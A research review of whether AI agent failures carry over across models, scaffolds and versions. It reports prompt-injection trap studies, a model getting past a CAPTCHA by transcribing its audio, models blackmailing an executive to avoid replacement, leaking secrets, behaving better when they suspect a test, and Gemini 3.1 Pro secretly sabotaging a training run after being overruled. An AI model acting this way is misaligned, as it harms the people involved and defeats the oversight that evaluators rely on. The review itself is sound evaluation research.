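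The results for whole agents support this conclusion less clearly. Without Llama-3, Claude was the most resistant to both deceptions and Qwen the least, and only GPT-4o and DeepSeek changed places in the ranking. Zhan and colleagues repeated the tests on five newer models and again found some overlap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gave the fewest wrong verdicts and entered the fewest traps, but Qwen3.5, which was in the middle on wrong verdicts (46.5%), entered 99% of the traps. Resistance to one deception may therefore partly predict resistance to the other, but five models are too few to show how well.

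Llama-3 is the most striking exception in the table, but its low trap rate is weak evidence of resistance because it rarely used the tools enough to reach a trap. It retrieved at least one paper and followed at least one reference in only eight of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in seven of those eight. A tester who tried GPT-4o's traps on Llama-3 would see almost no transfer and might conclude that Llama-3 lacks the weakness, even though most runs never tested for it. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested.

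The corrected rate, 87.5%, is also rough. With eight runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 53% to 98%. The definition of using the tools also excludes some relevant runs. Llama-3 entered the trap in about 25 runs, but about 18 of these did not meet the definition. Nor would a run in which the agent resisted the trap by becoming suspicious and stopping before it followed any reference. It would be fairer to choose tasks on which the agent reliably follows references when there are no traps, and then add the traps.

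The same problem can make less capable models look safer against prompt injections. *INFUSE* (2026), a comparison of 19 models, reports that attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the much smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. A tester would need to know how often each model read the planted text and could carry out its instructions before calling Nano more resistant. Mou and colleagues suggest that their smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was less affected by attacks because it is worse at following instructions in general.

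A model can also appear robust to transferred attacks because the attacks are out of date. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a fixed set of attacks never succeeded against two GPT-5.6 models. The researchers then tried attacker models that they had trained against each target on other tasks. These succeeded on the first try 41.7% of the time against one target and 10.4% against the other. Within ten tries, the rates rose to 72.5% and 29.9%.

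## Does a failure survive a change of scaffold?

Most of the comparisons so far changed the model. Other tests keep the model and the task the same and change the scaffold, which is the software around the model. In one such test on coding tasks, 89% of a scaffold's failures recurred when the same model ran in another scaffold. In a second test, the figure for one model was 25%. Scaffolds cause some failures, but chance and task difficulty also affect these numbers.

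### How a scaffold can create, hide or change a failure

A scaffold runs tools and manages the model's context. According to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *When Agents Fail*, it also handles retries, stores notes and files between steps, and enforces permissions and limits. Any of these functions can cause a task to fail or prevent it from failing.

A scaffold can hide what a model needs by shortening tool output, as in the Linux diagnosis agent that Sehgal and colleagues studied, or by leaving it out of a summary. When a task runs long, many scaffolds replace the history with a summary so that it fits in the model's context. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, describe a case involving a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold. The agent had edited several files in a Java project when Codex summarised the history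 and left out the edits. The model then behaved as if it had just started, wrote a new plan and waited for the user. No error message appeared. The same model might well have finished the job with the full history, although a model that inspected the files before planning might have noticed the edits anyway.

That case is one of 255 bugs that Chen and colleagues found among 3,037 reports from four open-source projects. Each bug needs a particular response from the model and a scaffold that handles it badly. In LangChain, a framework for building agents, one model answered with a polite greeting, and the scaffold crashed because it could not find an action in the text. Crashes made up 37 of LangChain's 47 bugs but two of Codex's 82, while 56 of the Codex bugs were silent errors. Users decide what to report, so these shares are rough.

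A scaffold's time limit on commands can also determine whether a mistake makes the run fail. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs in which Kimi K3 had to move text to the left of an image. In both, the model started the image editor GIMP with a script that never told it to quit, so the command hung. The scaffold Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, and Kimi had not set one, so the run waited until the task's 40-minute deadline. Another scaffold, openJiuwen, stopped the command after 300 seconds and told the model. Kimi then worked out that the script lacked a quit command, found that the image had already been saved, checked it and passed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this was partly luck, because the command had written its output before it was stopped. A tester who saw only the Pi run could wrongly conclude that Kimi cannot recover from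 a hung program, and one who saw only openJiuwen's pass or fail verdict would not learn that Kimi had made the mistake.

Retry and stopping rules can have the same effect. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi completed its design in OpenHands but then sent the same malformed edit four times, so OpenHands ended the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

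A rule that keeps the agent going can also produce behaviour that matters to safety testers. GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out of a website. In three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to solve the test, and in two of them the run ended there. The third, openJiuwen, automatically prompted the model twice to continue. GPT-6 Astra then installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. Of the three runs, the checker counted only this one as a success.

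Some failures involve no mistake by the model. In a scaffold comparison in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), two scaffolds gave the agent one copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, while the checker used a different one. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its copy, and the checker then crashed on that component.

A scaffold can also change how a model fails without changing how often. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, gave agents tasks that require certain evidence before acting, such as refunding a duplicate charge. On the cases that called for a single action, GLM-5.2 acted too early 66% of the time and took no action 1% of the time in the ZCode scaffold. In the Inspect scaffold, it acted too early 29% of the time and took no action 37% of the time. It failed about two thirds of the time in both. A checker that records only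 pass or fail would show most of these failures surviving the change of scaffold, even where the model had gone from acting too early to not acting.

### The same tasks in two scaffolds

Cuadron and Gupta reran 58 of their chains of coding requests with four models in three other scaffolds (Codex, OpenHands and Pi). Depending on the model and scaffold, 67% to 90% of the chains had the same result as in the original scaffold, mini-swe-agent. The four models had failed a total of 99 chains in mini-swe-agent, so rerunning these in three scaffolds gave 297 reruns. The published counts imply that 264 of those reruns failed again, a transfer rate of 89%. The base failure rate in the new scaffolds was 54%.

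In 139 of the 264 cases (53%), the model first failed at the same request in both scaffolds. Different models in a single scaffold first failed at the same request almost as often, in 44.6% of cases. This suggests that some requests tend to cause failures even when the scaffold or the model changes.

The new scaffolds also added failures. No new scaffold raised any model's completion rate. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 32 chains in mini-swe-agent but only 15 in Codex, and the number of chains in which it broke working code rose from 15 to 36. All but one of its 26 failures in mini-swe-agent recurred in Codex, but 18 of its 43 failures in Codex did not occur in mini-swe-agent. A search run in Codex would therefore have collected many failures that depend on the scaffold, while a search run in mini-swe-agent would have found almost none. A few of the added failures are poor evidence about any model,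 such as four chains in Pi that stalled in a single command for more than two hours.

Lin and colleagues compared two scaffolds, Qwen Code and Inspect, on 570 cases of their evidence-gathering tasks. They ran Qwen3.8-Flash three times per case in each scaffold and counted a case as passed if at least two of the three runs succeeded. The results differed on 134 cases, of which 75 passed only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect. These differences mostly cancel out, so the average success rates are within three percentage points of each other. If results in the two scaffolds were unrelated, they would have differed on about 270 cases. The published rates suggest that roughly 73% of the cases that failed in Qwen Code also failed in Inspect, compared with about 41% of all cases.

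Failures survived a change of scaffold far less often in the comparison by Dan and colleagues. They ran three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks, once in each of three scaffolds. The table gives the counts for two of the scaffolds, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Failed in mini-swe-agent | Failed in Pi | Failed in both | Expected in both by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28 | 22 | 7 | 1.0 |
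| Kimi K3 | 16 | 26 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Inkling | 65 | 102 | 38 | 10.3 |

GLM-5.3's pass rates in the two scaffolds are within one point of each other, yet only seven of its 28 failures in mini-swe-agent (25%) recurred in Pi. That is still about seven times the base failure rate of 3.4%, so the tasks that failed in mini-swe-agent were harder than average. GLM-5.3 also failed 15 tasks in Pi that it had passed in mini-swe-agent.

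### How much of the disagreement is chance?

Some of those 21 tasks might have passed on a second try in mini-swe-agent. Dan and colleagues counted one run per task in each scaffold, so their results can't show how many. Rerunning the tasks in the same scaffold would show this. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a review of experiments that add a skill or tool to an agent, makes the same point about comparisons of this kind.

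Taking a majority of three runs, as Lin and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If an agent passes a case with probability p, it passes at least two runs out of three with probability 3p² − 2p³. Two batches of three runs in the same scaffold will therefore have opposite majority results half the time when p = 0.5 and 19% of the time when p = 0.8. If a quarter of the 570 cases had p = 0.5 for Qwen and the rest always ended the same way, chance alone would produce about 71 of the 134 disagreements.

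*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming in a game engine, estimates this kind of noise with a simulated placebo. For each task, it pools two models' attempts into a single success rate, draws new results for both models from that rate, and counts how often the results disagree. The same method would work for two scaffolds, but it overstates the noise on tasks where the scaffolds really differ. If a model always passes a task in one scaffold and always fails it in the other, the pooled rate is 50%, so the simulated results vary at random even though the real results don't vary within either scaffold. Rerunning the model in its original scaffold avoids this problem.

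Cuadron and Gupta also ran each chain once per new scaffold, but other data give a rough idea of the replay rate. In *Continue or Restart?*, tasks explain at least 71% of the variance in results. These four models failed 43% of their tasks on average in mini-swe-agent. If tasks explain 71% of the variance here too, an agent with that failure rate would fail again on about 83% of its failures with no change of scaffold. The transfer rate of 89% is no lower than that. It is partly inflated because the models fail more often overall in the new scaffolds, but there is little sign that changing the scaffold helped them succeed where they had failed.

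Chance can't explain every difference between scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues ran every task four times with each pairing of model and scaffold. One of their benchmarks, LOCA-Bench, has 75 tasks that require planning over long contexts. MiniMax M3 solved 16 of them at least once in Pi and 70 at least once in Codex. So of the 59 tasks it failed all four times in Pi, it solved at least 54 at least once in Codex. Its average success rate was 13% in Pi and 87% in Codex. A search for tasks that MiniMax M3 fails in Pi would have found dozens with a 100% replay rate, and most of those failures would have disappeared in Codex.

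### What variance decomposition can show

Dan and colleagues also measured the scaffold's effect using variance decomposition, which makes it look tiny. This method divides the variation in results among the factors that might explain it. Each run scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so if a share p of all runs pass, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p). The share that the task explains is the variance of the tasks' average scores divided by this total variance. The same calculation gives the shares for the model and the scaffold, and the rest is the residual.

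Across their 642 tasks, three models and three scaffolds, the task explained 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the particular pairing of model and scaffold 0.36%. The scaffold's share is small because average pass rates were close, at about 94% for mini-swe-agent, 92% for Pi and 95% for OpenCode.

A scaffold can change which tasks fail without changing the average pass rate. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks in two scaffolds. It always fails tasks 1 to 20 in scaffold A and tasks 21 to 40 in scaffold B, and passes the rest. The pass rate is 80% in both, so the scaffold explains 0% of the variance in outcomes. The task explains 37.5%, and the other 62.5% is residual. These figures resemble those of Dan and colleagues, even though no failure in this example survives the change of scaffold and none is due to chance.

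They ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, so their 65.0% residual includes both swaps of this kind and chance variation. The 0.29% figure therefore shows that these scaffolds hardly changed the average score, but it doesn't show that failures carry over from one scaffold to another. The counts for GLM-5.3 show that many did not.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a more detailed decomposition on about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They wanted to know whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order, and they measured this with inter-scaffold reliability:

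ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_TM / n) / (σ²_M + σ²_TM / n + σ²_MS + σ²_e / n)

Here n is the number of tasks, σ²_M is the variance in the models' overall ability, and σ²_TM is how much the models differ in which tasks they do better at. These differences appear under both scaffolds, so they count as agreement. σ²_MS is how much the models differ in which scaffolds suit them, and σ²_e covers everything else, including chance. These two count as disagreement. If σ²_M is 1 and σ²_MS is 0.5, for example, the reliability approaches 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, as the number of tasks grows. Adding tasks can't raise it above that, because some models would still suit one scaffold better than the other.

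The estimates ran from 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents must reproduce scientific results. The lower figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

These numbers concern rankings, not individual failures. The formula leaves out how much a scaffold makes a particular task harder for every model, because that doesn't change the models' order. If one scaffold cut off long tool results and another didn't, every model might get the wholesaler's total wrong in the first and right in the second, but the models could still rank in the same order under both.

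Hardy and colleagues estimated that missing term separately. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. This suggests that changing the scaffold changes which tasks an agent solves, and in similar ways for different models. But the evidence is limited because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and nearly all included one built specially for that benchmark. Such a scaffold probably differs more from a general one than mini-swe-agent does from Pi.

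### Does each scaffold have its own way of failing?

If scaffolds affect different models in similar ways, each scaffold may also have a typical pattern of failures. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, looked for such patterns by running two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work. Pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. For a given model, they differed between scaffolds by at most eight percentage points, but the failures looked less alike.

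| Scaffold | Model | Reasoning | Verification | Out of time | Out of turns | Hang or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 20 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 16 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenHands | Qwen | 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| OpenHands | MiniMax | 1 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Vats and Golev interpret a reasoning failure in Goose as a case where the agent got stuck and stopped without committing to a wrong solution, and a verification failure as a case where an agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution. They conclude that each scaffold has a characteristic pattern of failures that largely doesn't depend on the model.

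The case for a scaffold fingerprint is strongest for OpenHands. With both models, it had few reasoning failures and was the only scaffold with verification failures. Goose and OpenCode are less distinct, since reasoning failures are the largest group in both. Goose also ran out of turns eight times with MiniMax but only once with Qwen. Some of the differences between scaffolds come from their settings. All three had a 15-minute time limit, but only Goose and OpenHands also had a 40-turn limit, so OpenCode could not run out of turns.

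A pattern can also recur across scaffolds without the same tasks failing. Vats and Golev don't report how many tasks failed under both scaffolds, but the width of their confidence intervals implies that Goose and OpenCode gave different results on only about six of the 50 tasks with MiniMax and seven with Qwen.

### When a new scaffold reverses the comparison

Two studies from October 2026 found much larger effects. Li and colleagues tested five models in four scaffolds, and also tested two of the models in their makers' own scaffolds. On 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 solved more than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands (36 to 31) but only half as many in Pi (19 to 38).

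Each score comes from one counted run per task, so the standard error of a difference between two scores is up to about five tasks. Claude's drop of 17 tasks from OpenHands to Pi is too large to plausibly be luck, even though it is one of the largest gaps among many comparisons. Its lead of five tasks over GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands could easily be luck. The results are good evidence that Claude does worse in Pi than in OpenHands on these tasks, and weaker evidence that it is better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands.

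The run records suggest why scaffolds suit some models better than others. Pi sets no time limit on commands, and 34 Pi runs across two benchmarks got stuck in a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra sets its own limit on more than half of its commands in Pi, so the missing default harms it less. A model that doesn't set its own limits would lose at most a few minutes to a hung command in openJiuwen. It would still have the weakness, but searching for failures in openJiuwen would be much less likely to reveal it.

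Li and colleagues compared whole scaffolds that differed in tools, prompts and limits, so they can't tell which part caused a given difference in results. Faults outside the agent also lower the scores of some model-scaffold pairings. In 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4, an error at the model's provider cut off a turn, and the study scored these runs as failures.

Zhang and colleagues did four runs per task, so chance is a smaller concern. On 45 tasks that require fixing bugs in real software, MiniMax M3 solved 63% in OpenCode and 31% in Codex, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 32% and 36%. MiniMax therefore led in OpenCode but trailed in Codex. With MiniMax, Codex did much better than Pi on the long planning tasks but much worse than Pi on these.

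Their most extreme case shows how hard such differences can be to explain. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spanning several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 70 out of 100 in OpenCode and 12 in both Codex and Pi. Yet all of the Codex runs and 99% of the Pi runs ended normally and gave the checker something to grade, compared with 88% in OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model had planned actions in its reasoning and then failed to carry them out. They found this in 40.5% of the Pi runs, 6.75% of the Codex runs and none of the OpenCode runs. But within Pi and Codex, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this fault accounts for almost none of the gap.

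## Does a failure survive the next version of the model?

Developers replace their models every few months, so a configuration that makes a model fail often outlasts that model. Only some failures carry over to the successor. Gemini 3 Pro followed about a third as many planted instructions as Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same set. In a scenario that gave models an incentive to blackmail, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, and Anthropic reports a rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But a failure can return after a version that seemed free of it, and a newer model can pass an old test while still having the weakness the test was meant to detect.

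### Learning from weaker versions

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) presents a testing method based on the idea that versions of an agent share failures. Its agents learned by trial and error to drive a simulated car or control a simulated humanoid body. A well-trained agent fails so rarely that testing it in random situations can miss its failures entirely.

Earlier in training, however, the same agent failed often. Uesato and colleagues trained a predictor on records of these weaker versions to estimate, from the starting conditions of an episode (one attempt at the task), how likely the agent is to fail. To find failures of the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent on those with the highest predicted risk. Random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find a failure in one of the two domains and 3,100 times as many in the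 other.

The predictor also helps to estimate how often the finished agent would fail in ordinary use. The tester runs risky conditions more often than they would normally occur and then corrects for this. If p(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x, and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

estimated failure rate = average of F × p(x) / q(x)

where F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If a sharp bend comes up 50 times as often in the test as in ordinary driving, each crash there counts as a fiftieth of a crash.

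The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to those of its weaker versions, only less often. If training had removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor would steer the search away from the new kind. The estimated failure rate would still be right on average, as long as every condition in which the agent can fail has some chance of being drawn, but a tester might run thousands of episodes without seeing the new failure. The assumption is about kinds of failure more than exact situations. When Uesato and colleagues replayed the exact starting conditions that had broken earlier versions, they sometimes found no failures.

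Two releases of a commercial language model can differ much more than two snapshots from one training run, because the developer may have changed the data, model size and training methods. The assumption still fits the office agents that Styles and Miller tested. Newer versions treated five search results as the full set less often, but they didn't stop doing it.

### The same attacks on two Gemini models

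When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 successful attacks from the prompt-injection competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is uneven because some attacks were chosen for having broken Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none for having broken Gemini 3 Pro.

The published numbers limit how much this selection can matter. The collection has at most nine attacks per model in each of 41 scenarios, so at most 369 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 worked on that model again, about 36% of the attacks taken from other models must also have worked on it. At most about 19% of the attacks from other models can have worked on Gemini 3 Pro, even if none of the 369 did. The newer model therefore resisted this set better, and the selection can't explain the whole difference.

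A new version of a model may still have weaknesses that the existing set of attacks doesn't cover, since none of those attacks were designed against it. A tester should also keep settings the same when comparing versions, because the same attacks worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't.

Counts from separate searches are much harder to interpret, because each search used its own tasks and went to a different depth. The counts therefore partly measure how much each search found to work on. In ProbeAgent, the number of failure groups fell from 35 for GLM-5 to six for GLM-5.2, but rose from eight for Claude Opus 4.8 to 24 for Claude Opus 5, and from 52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 56 for Claude Sonnet 5.

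Huang and colleagues also ran each pair of versions on the same tasks and found no statistically significant difference in any of the three pairs (p = 0.45 for GLM, 0.38 for Sonnet and 0.13 for Opus). These tests could have detected only very large differences. Each Opus version ran 18 trials. Their results differed in seven, and the same version did better in six of those. It would have had to do better in all seven for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

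### A blackmail scenario tuned on two Claude models

In Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study, testers tuned a scenario on particular models and then ran it on many others. The model plays an email agent at a fictional company and is instructed to promote American interests. The emails it reads show that the company is changing direction and will replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair.

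Anthropic's researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to do harm. They also closed off the harmless options. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached.

The researchers then ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed blackmail in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, Sonnet 3.6 in 87%, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. The rates were much lower for GPT-4o (15%), Claude Haiku 3.5 (10%) and Qwen3-235B (9%). Llama 4 Maverick committed blackmail in 12% of runs, but only after a small addition to the prompt. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model committed blackmail. The base failure rate was therefore close to zero, and nearly all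 of these failures transferred because of the conditions the researchers had built in.

Several of the 16 models were successive versions from one company, and two more scenarios tested them. One kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict over goals. In the other, the model faced no threat of replacement but could leak secret documents to a rival company that shared its goal.

| Model | Blackmail (threat and conflict) | Blackmail (threat only) | Leak (conflict only) |
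|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |

Two of these failures almost disappeared between Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7 but became more common again in Sonnet 4. A tester who compared only the first two versions might have concluded that the failures were nearly gone. Between Opus 3 and Opus 4, blackmail became more common and leaking less common. So failures don't become steadily rarer with each release, although they did in the training runs that Uesato and colleagues used.

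A low blackmail rate can also mean that a model misunderstood the situation. In a more extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. The researchers left out any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs even when it had no conflict with him, since it had probably misread the scenario. Their chart shows ten of the 16 models, omitting Sonnet 3.5, Opus 3 and the four models with the lowest blackmail rates. If GPT-4o partly avoided blackmail because it didn't grasp what the emails implied, the rise from its 15% to GPT-4.1's 80% may come from better comprehension rather than worse values.

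### Three explanations for a failure that disappears

The blackmail almost vanished in later Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% for Claude Opus 4.5. A drop like this has three main explanations. The developer may have fixed the weakness, the developer may have trained the model on the test or something close to it, or the model may recognise the test and behave better because of that. All three predict the same score on the old test but different results elsewhere.

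| Explanation | Failures in very different situations | Failures in the old test when the model thinks it is real |
|---|---|---|
| The weakness was repaired | Rare | Rare |
| The model trained on the test | Still common | Rare |
| The model recognises the test | Rare if they also look like tests | Still common |

The developer's training records can answer part of this question. Of its released models, Anthropic trained only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on made-up scenarios similar in structure to the blackmail test. Sonnet 4.5 passes that test but misbehaves far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the training scenarios caused the difference.

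Kutasov and colleagues have better evidence. They gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and measured how often each copy misbehaved in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Without extra training, the average rate was 22%. Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model turned down a similar temptation lowered it only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and to about 1% with almost three times as much training text.

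This kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. A developer that checked only the three scenarios would have seen a large improvement and lost its best means of detecting the problem.

Training on very different material worked better. One set of conversations showed the model advising a user who faces an ethical dilemma, with no tools and no threat to the model. Training on these conversations matched the improvement on the three scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better in the audit. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AI systems. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Memorising the test is a much less plausible explanation for an improvement when the training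 doesn't resemble the test.

They also have a plausible explanation of what needed fixing. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so the model had little practice behaving well as an agent. Consistent with this, adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to chat-based training reduced the failures faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

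#### When the model recognises the test

Models may also recognize the audit as a test, and good results don't rule this out. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models can't have read about it during that training, but they might still notice that a scenario is artificial. Later models may also have seen descriptions of the scenario or its public code during training.

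Anthropic measured how much recognizing a test might matter by asking Opus 4 to decide, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, the model classified the situation as real in 21.4% and as a test in 64.8%, and chose neither in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as a test.

A newer version could therefore score much lower just by recognising more tests. If it called every run a test and otherwise behaved like Opus 4, its blackmail rate would be 6.5%, even though it would act the same as before when it thought the situation was real. But 100 such runs would produce six or seven cases of blackmail on average, and the chance of none is about one in 800. Recognition alone doesn't fully explain a rate of zero, unless models that recognise tests more confidently also behave better in them.

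These figures show only a correlation. Something in a particular attempt might make the model both more suspicious and less willing to commit blackmail. What a model writes about its situation also may not match what drives its behaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which suspecting a test did not go with better behaviour. The scenario puts the model in charge of a training run at an AI company, after its objections to the run have been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the run in seven of the 12 attempts in which it mentioned that this might be a test, and in four of the eight in which it did not.

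Splitting the results by the model's comments about the situation is therefore useful but not conclusive. A tester can also make the scenario more realistic and see whether the failure comes back. If it does, the newer version probably still has the weakness. If it doesn't, the weakness is more likely to have been fixed, though the model may have recognised the more realistic scenario as a test too.

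### Old tests that no longer find failures

A fixed set of old tests can make a new model look safer than it is. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven current models. Stored prompts sent unchanged caused almost no failures, but all seven had substantial failure rates when one model wrote new tests and used earlier results to decide what to try next.

This doesn't show that old failures had disappeared, because the stored prompts were not a record of failures in earlier versions of these models. Of the 3,254 prompts, 3,054 came from two public benchmarks, Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent, and the team wrote the other 200. The models may have improved, been trained on the benchmarks or recognised the prompts. Some prompts may also never have worked well in this form, since the collection stores test prompts based on known attacks instead of the raw attacks.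 To measure whether failures survive, a tester would have to run the same prompts on the older versions too.

The contrast still shows that a model can pass thousands of stored tests and remain easy to break. The two GPT-5.6 models in *Climbing the Hill* are another example. Stored tests can show whether known failures persist, but finding new failures requires a new search.

Fresh searches are harder to compare across versions, because the result depends on which models write and judge the tests. In another experiment, Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 with all 49 combinations of seven test-writing models and seven judges, and its failure rate ranged from 8% to 77%. If a company tested its new version with a stronger test-writing model than it used for the old one, the new version could look worse even if it had improved.

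### Unfairness to the source model

Choosing tests because one model fails them also makes that model look worse than its successors. Suppose an old and a new version are run on the same 100 tasks. Each always fails 20, and ten of these are tasks that both fail. If a search against the old version collects the 20 tasks it fails, the new version will fail only ten of them. The failure rate then seems to have halved, although the two versions are equally reliable across the 100 tasks. If the search were run against the new version instead, the old one would seem to fail half as often.

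Rerunning the old version removes failures that happened by chance, but not this bias. The ten tasks that only the old version fails reveal real weaknesses, but the collection has no tasks that only the new version fails. Developers who keep testing new models on old models' failures will tend to see progress even when each new model replaces old weaknesses with as many new ones.

Anthropic's blackmail study has the same limitation. Its researchers tuned the scenarios on two Claude models and did not run a similar search on other companies' models. They point out that such a search might have found scenarios in which those models did badly and Claude didn't. The high blackmail rates for Gemini and GPT-4.1 are therefore stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the high rate for Opus 4, but the ranking of the 16 models means little.

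Lynch and colleagues give a similar warning about their sabotage scenario, which they refined mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran it 20 times per model and counted how often the model interfered with the training run without permission, openly or in secret.

| Model | Runs with interference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 20 | 43–82% |
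| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |

The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other changes between neighbouring versions could easily be. Although the researchers refined the scenario mainly on Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 did no better, so the bias from that refinement wasn't strong enough here to make the next version look safer.

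The bias may matter more for secret sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret, while the other 11 models together interfered in secret once in 220 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be unusually prone to secret sabotage, or a search focused on another model might have found a version of the scenario that makes that model do it. Gemini 3.5 Flash interfered in eight runs and never in secret, but it is a smaller type of model as well as a newer one, so we can't attribute the difference to the version alone.

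## Does the exact configuration transfer, or the condition behind it?

A new agent that passes an old failing configuration may still have the old weakness. If the wholesaler's next agent gets the total right only because it never encounters the truncated list, it could still fail when a mailbox search silently leaves out half the invoices. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Agent Hacks Agents* that when a stored attack stops working, the weakness may be gone, or the attack may no longer fit the agent.

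A tester can learn more by putting the suspected condition into new configurations, or by repairing it and seeing which agents improve.

### Sibling tests

Huang and colleagues use ProbeAgent to build sibling tests, which are new tasks that keep the suspected cause of a failure but change the configuration. ProbeAgent builds each test from an explanation of the error, what in the task triggered it and what the agent should have done. For example, if an agent analysed a CSV file but stopped before saving the required report, a sibling test might ask it to query a database and save the result as JSON.

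The same agent attempts each sibling, and a model judges whether the original error has recurred. In this example, neither a wrong calculation nor a failed attempt to save the file would count. If the error recurs several times in one sibling, it counts once. ProbeAgent proposed 239 explanations and had the budget to test 119.

| Result | ProbeAgent's label | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error recurred in at least two thirds of siblings | Agent behaviour | 20 |
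| Error recurred in some siblings, but fewer than two thirds | Weak | 26 |
| Error recurred in no sibling | Task-specific | 48 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | Unverified | 25 |

Among the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half recurred in none of them and about a fifth met the criterion for agent behaviour. Many failures therefore did not generalise in the way the explanation predicted, even within one agent. The explanation may have named the wrong trigger, in which case the agent could still have a habit that the siblings didn't test.

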